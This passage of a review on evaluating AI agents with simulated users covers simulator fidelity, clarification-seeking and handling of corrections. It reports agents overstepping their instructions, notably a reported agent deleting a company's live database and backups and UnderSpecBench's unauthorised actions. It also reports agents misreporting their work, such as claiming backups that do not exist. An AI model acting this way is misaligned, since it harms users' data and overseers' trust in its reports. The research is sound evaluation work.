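| Model alone, no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator predicted people's results less accurately than a test with no user. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it made them look far more successful than they were. Training fixed much of this, though with Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than no user. The test questions were new, but the subject areas, models and pool of participants were the same as in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the simulator would predict how people do with a model released a year later.

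### How simulated users differ from people

Shao and colleagues tested agents with both simulated and real users in *Collaborative Gym* (2024), a framework for evaluating work that people and agents do together. Using both lets researchers try many designs in simulation and then test the promising ones with people. Two later projects gave real people the instructions written for the simulated customers in τ-bench, an existing benchmark.

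In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A gap that size could easily separate two different agents on a leaderboard.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, stay polite and go along with the agent's errors.

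| Measure | People | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that were short | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues (GPT-4o as user) |
| Messages that were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues (GPT-4o as user) |
| Messages that expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues (GPT-4o as user) |
| Messages that contained a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
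| Failures due to the agent | 24.5% | 48.9% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Failures due to the user | 62.2% | 40.0% | Seshadri and colleagues |

The last two rows matter most to a developer. A developer who studies only simulated failures will mostly see agents carrying out clear requests badly, and will work on that. With people, the more common cause of failure was that the user misunderstood something or left something out. Seshadri and colleagues classified only 45 failures with simulated users and 45 with people, so the percentages are rough.

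The people in both projects were playing a role too. A participant who forgets to mention an order number from someone else's instructions isn't quite like a customer waiting for her own parcel, so some of the "user" failures may come from this set-up. The set-up can hardly explain why the simulated customers were so much more polite, since both groups worked from similar instructions.

The simulated results were also further from the real ones for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English too, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%. A test with one standard simulated customer would have missed both problems.

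Zhou and colleagues found that more capable language models weren't consistently better at simulating people. They rated similarity to people on an index from 0 to 100 that combined behaviour, task success and ratings. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Such training can help on conversations like those in the training data, as it did for Chang and colleagues, but it doesn't necessarily produce a good general-purpose simulated user.

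Instructing simulators to behave more like people gave mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some features of its behavior moved closer to people's, but its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success when they asked simulated users to be less polite, which reduced the gap for some of the groups that the simulator had matched worst.

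### How to validate a simulator

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of research participants, describes a common approach it calls "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model reproduces some human results and then treat it as interchangeable with people. In one study the paper discusses, the match varied widely from one survey item to another. A simulator that matches people on airline bookings may therefore fail to match them on refund reports, so a researcher needs some human sessions from the task she is studying. If she uses some of those sessions to improve the simulator, she should keep others aside to test it.

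**1. Compare the messages.** Count the length and number of messages, the questions, the details given at the start and the objections. Zhou and colleagues score the match on each measure as

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's value and H is the human one. For polite messages, 15.3% against 49.0% gives a match of 48 out of 100. For short messages, 29.0% against 1.0% gives 7. The researcher should also look at the spread, because a simulator can match people's average message length by making every message average.

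**2. Compare the outcomes.** Overall success can hide large errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks so that simulated success was spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. With people in the United States the average was 45.2%, only about five points lower. But on the tasks where the simulated user never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, and on those where it succeeded 60% of the time, people managed 39.0%. To catch this, the researchers averaged the size of the gap over the difficulty levels:

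calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |people's successᵢ − simulated successᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of human sessions at level i. The result was 15.1 points, three times the difference between the averages. Some of the 15.1 points would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the difficulty levels came from only five runs per task. When all five runs of a task failed, the cause was probably bad luck as well as difficulty. A researcher can avoid this problem by sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring success with another.

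**3. Comparing how systems rank.** Suppose the retail chain is choosing between two agents. Agent A asks about anything unclear, while Agent B guesses and continues. The chain tests both on 100 jobs, and in half of them the opening request leaves something out.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *With people* | | | |
| Complete requests solved (of 50) | 35 | 40 | |
| Incomplete requests solved (of 50) | 35 | 20 | |
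| Total | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| *With the simulator* | | | |
| Complete requests solved (of 50) | 35 | 40 | |
| Incomplete requests solved (of 50) | 27 | 28 | |
| Total | 62 | 68 | 65 |

The simulator matches people's average success exactly and still picks the wrong agent. On the incomplete requests, it sometimes volunteers the missing detail without being asked, which rescues B. It also gives vague answers to questions, which hurts A. If e is the simulator's error for each agent, then

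simulated gap = real gap + (e_A − e_B) = 10 + (−8 − 8) = −6

The formula also shows when a biased simulator still ranks agents correctly. If it had raised both agents' scores by 14 points, the totals would have been wrong, but A would still have won. An error affects the ranking when it differs between agents, which is likely when the agents treat their users differently.

The studies by Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. each tested only one agent with people. They show that simulated scores can be wrong, but not how often those scores would lead someone to choose the wrong system. Measuring that requires human sessions with several agents, preferably ones that work in different ways. Small differences will still be hard to check, because telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 353 independent answers per agent, as calculated earlier, and a two-point difference takes thousands.

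**4. The final claim should rest on real participants.** Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and reporting whether the simulated ranking holds. This procedure fits the tiers Kulveit and colleagues proposed.

People are also needed for questions about the users themselves. When GPT-5.1 rated τ-bench conversations, it gave the agent much higher scores than people did for human-likeness, and higher scores for willingness to use it again. SWE-WhatIf's simulated user reads every action the agent takes, while a real developer may only skim them, so the simulation can't show whether people would catch a mistake. The retail chain could use simulated analysts to narrow ten agents to three, but it should have real analysts work with those three before it buys one.

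## Testing whether a system asks for missing information or permission

A simulated user can also hold information back on purpose. The researcher takes a complete request, removes a detail the agent needs, and gives that detail to the simulated user. The agent then has to do three things:

1. *Notice* that it lacks something.
2. *Ask* a question that gets the missing detail.
3. *Use* the answer in its work.

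The researcher should also run the complete request to find out how well the agent does with all the information and whether it asks needless questions.

*AM-Bench* (2026) sorts gaps in a request by whether they affect the goal, the context or a constraint, and by whether the information is ambiguous or missing. "Show how refunds are doing" has an ambiguous goal. A request that leaves out which database holds the refunds is missing context, and "don't change anything important" is an ambiguous constraint.

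Some missing information doesn't affect how well an agent does a task, so the agent doesn't need to ask for it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent can guess when it should ask, or ask when it could find out for itself. Let p be the probability that its guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost of answering a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask rather than guess when

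p × L > c

Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of picking the wrong date for the refund report. If it guesses wrong, the analyst loses 60 minutes. Answering a question takes her 5 minutes, mostly because she has to get back to what she was doing. The agent should guess only if its chance of being wrong is below 5/60, or about 8%, so in this case it should ask.

The system can also look for the answer itself. Suppose it has a 40% chance of finding the finance department's rule in last year's report, and searching requires nothing from the analyst.

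| What the agent does | Expected cost to the analyst |
|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes |
| Asks at once | 5 minutes |
| Searches, then asks if it finds nothing | 0.6 × 5 = 3 minutes |

The same formula applies to permission, but L can be far larger. If a mistake would destroy a database and set work back by 10,000 minutes, a five-minute question is worth asking even when the chance of a mistake is only 0.1%. Searching also helps less, because the files may show how to delete a table but not whether the analyst would allow it.

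### Removing details from software tasks

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested coding agents on 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from real Python projects. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary without the details needed to solve it. The agents worked under three conditions:

- *Full*: the agent gets the complete issue and can't ask questions.
- *Hidden*: the agent gets only the summary and can't ask questions.
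- *Interaction*: the agent gets the summary and can question a simulated user, who has the complete issue and knows which files need changing.

All six models solved more issues in the Interaction condition than in the Hidden one, by up to 74% in relative terms, but fewer than in the Full condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full performance, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The Sonnet 4 figure needs some caution because the paper gives the model's Interaction solve rate as 41.8% in the text, but one of its tables implies about 62%.

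The prompt in this experiment told agents that details were missing and required them to ask, so it didn't test whether they would notice. For that, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the complete issue or the summary at random, with mild, moderate or strong encouragement to ask if anything was unclear. Some of the results were:

| Model and encouragement | Asked about a complete issue | Didn't ask about an incomplete one |
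|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, mild | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, mild | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 0% | 100% |

Llama missed the fewest incomplete issues only because it asked questions about nearly every issue, including the complete ones. On a test with only incomplete issues, it would have looked like the best of the six models.

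Which prompt is better depends on how often requests are incomplete. In the refund example, the analyst loses 18 minutes on average when the system guesses on an incomplete request, and 5 minutes whenever it asks a question. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, if half of all requests are incomplete, the analyst loses 7.8 minutes per job under mild encouragement and 3.7 under moderate encouragement. If only 2% are incomplete, the losses are 0.3 and 1.3 minutes. Moderate encouragement is better only when more than about 11% of requests are incomplete, so the retail chain would need to look at a sample of its analysts' real requests before choosing.

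The study counted questions only in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that explored the code for longer before asking would count as having missed the gap. This is a weakness because agents that explored first asked better questions. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code, then asked about things they couldn't learn from it. They asked roughly four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, used six questions to get only slightly more information, and the code already answered some of them.

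Qwen also had trouble using information from the user. After the user told it which files to change, it often searched for them again. It solved 52% of the issues where it had this information and 55% of the others, though the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

The summaries left out more than real users' vague reports usually do, since real reports often still contain error messages or pieces of code. The gaps should therefore have been easier to notice, which makes the high miss rates more worrying. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask more readily.

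### Giving one instruction in pieces

People often supply missing details later without being asked. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

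The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 conversations that cost about $5,000 in total. Every model did worse when the instruction came in pieces, with an average relative drop of 39%. GPT-4.1's score on writing database queries, for example, fell from 93 to 46 out of 100. When the models got all the pieces in one message as a list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction explains little of the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction into just two messages also lowered performance.

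Laban and colleagues divided the loss into ability and reliability. For each instruction they took the ten scores and calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For example, if a model's good runs score 95 and its bad runs 75 when it gets the whole instruction, changes of that size would lower the good runs to about 80 and the bad runs to about 37.

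This division probably overstates how much ability the models keep. In four of the six kinds of task, each run was scored as either right or wrong. A model that succeeds in six runs out of ten has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, so its aptitude score is 100. If it had succeeded in every run before, the whole fall would count as lost reliability. The result does show that models could often still solve a task in some of their runs.

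Models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93 when it got the complete instruction at once and 59 when it got the instruction in pieces over several messages. Reminders helped somewhat. The score rose to 65 when the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message, and to 77 when the user repeated them once at the end. An analyst whose conversation has gone wrong would probably do better to start a new one with all her requirements in the first message.

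The experiment tests whether a model can wait for details and use them when they arrive. It doesn't reward good questions, because the simulated user reveals the next piece of information even if the model asks nothing.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test in September with some newer models. On a 100-point scale, the drops were:

| Model | Points lost when the instruction came in pieces |
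|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The problem therefore persists, though the newest models lost less. Comparing these figures with the 2025 ones is not a sound way to measure progress. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the earlier study, averaged over the six kinds of task, so the set-up must explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues also scored only one conversation per instruction for each model, so their results can't show whether reliability has improved.

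They then replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, so the earlier replies explain a small part of the overall drop. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks where the model had to choose and call software tools, but fell by 13 points in programming, where an earlier draft is presumably useful. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of drop on questions that require combining several facts, even when the system could search documents.

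### Acting beyond what an instruction allowed

A wrong guess does more damage when the agent can delete data. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company that made software car-rental businesses relied on. An agent reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups while working on a task in the test environment.

The paper's benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting old versions of code or restarting a service. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in three ways:

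- how clearly it states the action (four levels)
- how clearly it identifies the thing to act on (four levels)
- whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or live system (two levels)

The files and the correct action stay the same. After each run, a program checks what changed. An agent *oversteps* if it acts on the wrong thing or does more than the task requires.

| Agent | Acted | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs where it acted | Asked a question |
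|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83% | 46% | 56% | 2% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 58% | 32% | 56% | 11% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48% | 33% | 68% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 48% | 28% | 58% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48% | 27% | 56% | 45% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of runs that crossed a boundary as 55.8–67.8%, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27% to 46%. Which runs are counted affects how the agents compare. DeepSeek-v4 looks as careful as any other agent when it acts, but it overstepped most often overall because it hardly ever stopped to ask.

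Unclear targets caused most of the problems. When the instruction named exactly one target, 68% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 9% when the targets were vaguest. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of the time) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Under the expected-cost rule, however, greater potential damage (a larger L) should make an agent more willing to ask.

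Codex-5.1-mini asked the user questions three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking. If so, a developer could make the model ask more often by adding such a tool, without retraining it. But Codex-5.1-mini overstepped about equally often in both harnesses, so the extra questions seem to have replaced other ways of stopping, such as describing a plan without carrying it out.

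These percentages don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left most of the instructions incomplete and switched off the harnesses' permission prompts. No user was available to reply, so the test also can't show whether the agents would have used an answer.

Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Someone who approves nearly every prompt may stop reading them, and the prompts then interrupt her without preventing anything.

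### Varying how much the person takes part

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, tested what happens as the person's role grows. The benchmark has 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining, and it defines five levels of human agency:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| A1, full automation | The agent works alone |
| A2, minimal input | The agent works alone except at a few key points |
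| A3, equal partnership | The person and the agent go back and forth |
| A4, agent-assisted | The person leads and volunteers guidance |
| A5, human-driven | The person stays in control throughout, and the agent helps on request |

The experiments covered only A1, A3 and A4, and GPT-4.1 simulated the person by default. At A3 and A4, the person can clarify the task, give feedback on work in progress, and approve or block actions. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a simulated user who reveals information gradually and decides whether to grant permissions.

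HAS-Bench's measures of collaboration include:

- *Clarification quality* measures whether the agent's questions are precise, necessary and not repetitive.
- *Feedback utilization* measures whether the person's feedback was usable and the agent acted on it.
- *Control request justification* measures whether the agent asks for permission at the right time and for actions that call for it.
- *Human intervention rate* is the person's share of all the steps in a session.

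GPT-4.1 scores the quality of questions, feedback and permission requests only in sessions where they occur. An agent that asks one excellent question in 100 jobs could therefore get a perfect score for clarification, so researchers should also report how often the agent asked.

Moving from full automation to equal partnership raised the share of tasks solved by 8.4 percentage points, averaged over five models and six fields. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing. In customer service, some of the gain has a simple cause, which is that the simulated customer knows things the agent can't find out alone. The comparison is fairer in coding and research, where the agent had the whole task from the start. Wu, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 at all three levels in these fields:

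| | A1 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved (of 115) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research tasks solved (of 30) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Person's share of steps, coding | | 22% | 27% |
| Person's share of steps, research | | 7% | 14% |

In research tasks, moving from A3 to A4 doubled the person's share of the work and produced a net gain of one task, with eight newly succeeding and seven newly failing. In coding, 19 tasks newly succeeded and six newly failed. The researchers attributed the new failures to guidance that came too early or distracted the agent. The paper gives higher figures elsewhere for the person's share of steps at A3 (32% and 20%), so the size of that share is less certain than the fact that it increased.

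The collaboration scores for coding were uneven. At A3, GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 out of 1 for the quality of its questions but only 0.20 for using feedback and 0.15 for justifying its requests for permission. Scoring only the questions would have missed both weaknesses.

More participation also made the agents safer. On 35 tasks with actions that needed approval, equal partnership raised the share completed without an unauthorised action by an average of 26.9 percentage points. A further experiment allowed GPT-4.1 only one kind of contact with the person at a time. It avoided unauthorised actions on 51% of the tasks when it could only ask for clarification, and on 100% when it could only ask for permission. An agent can learn which database the analyst means by asking for clarification, but it still needs permission to delete it. The harness also sent risky actions to the person for approval,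 so the 100% was not due only to the agent's own judgement.

The paper has weaker evidence on how much of a user's time and attention questions take. In one airline booking, letting the user lead took 50% more turns than equal partnership and produced the same correct result. The simulated user's personality changed GPT-4.1's success rate by up to 22 points in coding and 63 in bargaining. GPT-4.1 was the agent, the user and the judge in these experiments, which may have made the collaboration go more smoothly than it would with people. A simulated user also doesn't lose its train of thought when an agent interrupts, so researchers need real participants to measure how much time and attention a question takes.

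## Testing whether a system accepts corrections while it works

An agent can ask the right questions at the start and still mishandle a later correction, such as the analyst's switch to purchase dates. To test this, researchers need a user who changes the request during the work and a measure of how well a result matches a request.

### Steering as movement towards a goal

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, supplied such a measure. (They are a different group from the one behind *ChatBench*.) They studied requests to rewrite a text, such as making it harder to read and a little longer. Each attribute of the text gets its own axis from 0 to 1, so any text is a point. Call the original text z₀, the text the user wants z*, and the text the model produces ẑ. Then

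steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

which is the straight-line distance between the request and the result. A model can miss by moving too little or too far in the right direction, or by changing something else. To separate these, the researchers split the error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = size of the part along the request / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = size of the part at right angles / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

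Miscalibration is measured relative to how much change the user asked for, and orthogonality is measured relative to how much change the model made. Zero is best for both.

Take a text with a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user wants it much harder to read but no more formal, so the target is (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.8). It has fallen 0.1 short on difficulty and raised formality by 0.4, so

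steering error = √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41

miscalibration = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

orthogonality = 0.4 / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.8

A result at (0.8, 0.4) would overshoot by 0.1 and have the same miscalibration of 0.25, but no side effects. In the refund report, leaving two of the twelve charts on the old dates is a miscalibration of 2/12, or about 0.17, and dropping stores from the report is a side effect.

Researchers should report both numbers, because a model can avoid side effects by doing nothing. Llama 3.1 8B returned the original text unchanged for 13% of the requests in one experiment.

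The main test had 2,048 requests and used simple formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error, 0.43, compared with 0.77 for picking levels at random. Larger models were better at changing the text by the requested amount but barely better at avoiding side effects. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality, the measure of side effects, at 0.72.

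The orthogonality of 0.72 probably overstates the side effects. Suppose a user asks for 0.4 more difficulty and 0.4 more formality, and the model raises only the difficulty. The model has changed nothing the user wanted to keep, but its orthogonality is 0.71 because its change is at an angle to the requested one. Each request in the main test asked for changes to three of the four attributes, so some of the 0.72 must come from the model making some requested changes more fully than others.

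A simpler comparison gives clearer evidence of side effects. When asked only to change the reading difficulty, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make harder texts more formal too. It also made larger errors when asked for harder but less formal text, or easier but more formal text (0.54), than when asked to move both in the same direction (0.40).

Telling the model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating several versions and keeping the closest one worked better. With four attempts, the small Llama 3.1 8B slightly outperformed a single attempt by GPT-4.1. But choosing the closest version requires a formula for its distance from the target, and nobody has one for a refund report. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce the error on just two attributes, which cut the average error from 0.30 to 0.12 but hardly changed orthogonality (0.15 before, 0.16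 after).

These models are old, and each got a single request with no later correction. The distinction between missing the target and causing side effects still helps in judging tests that include corrections.

### How RealCLI tests corrections

RealCLI, by Liu and colleagues, has 101 tasks for agents that work by typing commands, from cleaning up data to building small applications. The agent does each task in two modes, with the same starting files and the same final check:

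- In the *autonomous* mode, it gets the complete specification at the start and nobody interrupts.
- In the *collaborative* mode, it gets an incomplete request, and a scripted user supplies, corrects and revises the rest.

The average script contains about 16 pieces of information that the agent isn't given at the start. It also contains six *probes*, messages that create a situation to test one kind of behaviour. A language model, GLM 5.3, plays the user. It must quote the key sentences of each probe word for word, but it chooses when to send each probe based on how the work is going. It must also pass on all the information before ending the session, even if the agent never asks for it.

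The probes and some background checks cover five dimensions:

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Understandability | The plan fails partway. Does the agent revise it and tell the user? |
| Steerability | The user sets a limit early on. Does later work respect it? |
| Observation and recovery | A command falsely reports that it saved something. Does the agent check? |
| Trust calibration | Some checks failed, and the user asks whether everything passed. Does the agent admit the failures? |
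| Safety and risk awareness | The user approved one dangerous operation. Does the agent treat this as permission for the next one? |

Claude Opus 4.8 judges the sessions against 1,658 checklist items. About a third of the items use evidence from the files, either alone or together with the conversation. For example, an agent fails an item if it claims to have made a backup but the files contain none. The same judge found no harmful departures from the simulated user's script in 98% of sessions. GLM 5.3 and Opus 4.8 were also among the 11 models tested, so the judge graded its own sessions as well as other models'.

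### How RealCLI calculates its scores

The collaboration score, S, comes from four steps:

1. In each session, the agent passes a scenario only if it satisfies every item on that scenario's checklist.
2. Across all the tasks where the scenario came up, the agent gets 1 if it passed at least 75% of the time and 0 otherwise.
3. Averaging these ones and zeros gives scores for 22 subdimensions, and averaging those gives the five dimension scores.
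4. S is the average of the five.

If R is the share of tasks the agent solved in the collaborative mode, the joint score is

J = R × S

Claude Opus 5 had the highest joint score, in a harness called Terminus-2. It solved 62.4% of the tasks. Its dimension scores, in the order of the table, were 85, 40, 89, 43 and 43, which gives an S of 60.2% before rounding. So

J = 0.624 × 0.602 = 0.376, or 37.6%

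Opus 5's J of 37.6% is the product of two averages, each above 60%, so it looks much worse than either. It is not the share of sessions in which Opus 5 both solved the task and collaborated well.

Liu and colleagues also subtract the autonomous success rate from J, which is misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, this shows a fall of 50 points, from 58.5% to 8.5%. Its task success fell by only nine points, to 49.5%. The other 41 points come from multiplying that rate by its S of 17.1%. An agent that solved the same tasks in both modes would also appear to get worse unless its collaboration was perfect.

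The average for Opus 5 is even harder to interpret. It is 49.2% in the results table but 52.7% in the paper's introduction. The 49.2% combines success without a user, success with a user, and J, across three harnesses.

The thresholds have an even larger effect. A scenario has between two and three checklist items on average. If each has three, an agent that satisfies each item 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes a scenario 0.9³ = 73% of the time. This is below the threshold, so its S is 0. An agent that satisfies each item 92% of the time passes 78% of the time, and its S is 100%. Results near the threshold would vary in practice, because each scenario came up in only about 12 tasks, but a small difference in behaviour can produce a large difference in S.

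Passing a steerability scenario in nine of twelve tasks instead of eight usually adds 10 points to the steerability score. All 33 combinations of model and harness scored between 10 and 40, so the best and worst differ by about three scenarios.

Strict scoring makes sense for some of these behaviours. For example, an agent that asks before deleting a live database only 70% of the time is still dangerous. But RealCLI applies the same threshold to less serious matters, such as whether the agent avoids rereading a file. Researchers who use thresholds should set them according to the harm a failure would do, and publish the ordinary pass rates too.

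### New instructions and old ones

RealCLI's ordinary pass rates show the problem with corrections more clearly than its joint scores:

| What the agent had to do | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| Follow requirements that the user changed repeatedly | 98.8% |
| Revise the plan after hitting an obstacle | 80.2% |
| Keep to a constraint from earlier in the conversation | 54.4% |
| Recognise that the task had grown | 51.7% |
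| Deal with conflicting instructions | 29.3% |

Agents nearly always followed the latest instruction but often lost track of how it fitted with earlier ones. If the analyst had asked at the start to leave out online orders, the greater risk would be a new report that used the right dates but included those orders again. Agents should point out when two instructions conflict and let the user choose, but they did so less than a third of the time.

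She also couldn't rely on the agent's assurances. When agents failed to keep an earlier constraint, the delivered work broke it in 91.3% of cases. The judge could also check the conversation in some of these cases, and in 53.3% of those the agent had communicated correctly throughout. A test of steerability therefore has to examine the finished work as well as the replies.

The user made little difference to how many tasks the agents solved. In the Claude Code harness, agents solved an average of 46.8% of tasks with the user and 47.4% without. But 17.9% of runs changed from failure to success when the user was added, and 18.5% changed from success to failure. Some would have changed on a second run anyway, so running each mode twice would show how much of the change is due to the user.

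Most of the gains were on tasks where a later message spelled out a detail that the agent could check itself. Agents did worse mainly on tasks where a new request had to fit with existing constraints, and they often took the request as a replacement for the whole goal. The median run with a user also had 1.4 to 3.6 times as many tool calls, depending on the model.

S depended heavily on the harness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved similar shares of the tasks in Claude Code and Terminus-2 (57.4% and 54.5%), but its S was 53.5% in one and 14.6% in the other. The retail chain should therefore test an agent in the harness its analysts will use.

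In RealCLI, 91.0% of successful collaborative runs failed at least one collaboration scenario. Each task had six scenarios, so this doesn't mean that nine in ten sessions went badly as a whole. If the six are independent, an agent that passed each scenario 90% of the time would still fail at least one in 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of runs. A figure of 91% corresponds to passing each scenario about two-thirds of the time, which is still poor for something like asking permission.

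### When the user reveals requirements gradually

In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They took 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks and gave each agent either the full instructions or a simulated user who starts with a vague request, looks at the agent's code, and adds or corrects requirements one at a time. The same tests scored the results in both cases.

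| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The falls for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are too large to attribute to chance, but the one for Sonnet 4.6 could easily be chance. The user also made the work more expensive, raising the average cost of an Opus 4.8 run from $5.09 to $11.80.

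Finding out what the user wanted was only part of the difficulty. By the end, GPT-5.5 and both Claude models had addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, according to a model that graded their code. GPT-5.5 also classified the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful runs. About a third of the causes were technical mistakes, and another third were requirements that the user had mentioned but the agent had forgotten. Kimi K2.6, by contrast, usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could say anything else.

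In about 12% of the classified causes, the benchmark was at fault because the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement. Results also depended on which model played the user. Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% of the tasks when GPT-5.5 played the user and 22.7% when Opus 4.7 did.

Another experiment suggests that users who reveal things slowly caused only a small part of the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues replaced their demanding user with a neutral one who gave out most of the requirements when asked. With Opus 4.7 playing the user in both cases, Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with the neutral user and 22.7% with the demanding one. About 21 points of the 28-point drop from 50.7% therefore remained with the neutral user. Something else about the set-up must explain most of the drop, perhaps that exact names and formats got lost when the user passed on the instructions. A researcher could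 check this by having the user paste the original instructions in full.

The demanding user imitates the most common kind of user in the SWE-chat coding sessions, a senior developer who sends short, critical messages and leaves all the coding to the agent. A newer benchmark, *SWE-Journey* (2026), has four kinds of user based on real interactions.

### When the user edits the work

People can also correct an agent by changing its work directly. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found changes by the user in 59% of the SWE-chat sessions, then tested what agents do when such a change is wrong.

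For each of 200 bug-fixing tasks, they ran three models to find the code that matters to the solution. A separate agent then wrote a small, plausible edit to that code, about seven lines long. The researchers kept the edit only if:

- the tests fail with the edit alone
- the tests pass with the known correct fix alone
- the tests fail with both together

The agent being tested therefore can't succeed without dealing with the edit. When the agent reaches the relevant code, the software makes the edit and sends a message attributing it to the user. This can happen up to three times.

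The nine models' success rates were on average 7.7 percentage points lower when they had to handle these edits than when they worked alone. GPT-5.5 dropped 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 dropped 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B dropped 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth, so a ranking of agents working alone would have been a poor guide to how well they handled the edits.

SWE-Touch has better controls than the other benchmarks here. In one control, the simulated user made small helpful edits, and the share of tasks that seven models solved fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for the conflicting edits. In another, four models got the messages without any edits, and their results changed by between −2 and +3 points. Interruptions alone did little harm, and the losses came from what the conflicting edits did to the code.

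In 63.3% of the failures the researchers examined, the agent left the conflicting code in place. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in only 17.2% of its failures. It more often replaced the user's code with something that was also wrong.

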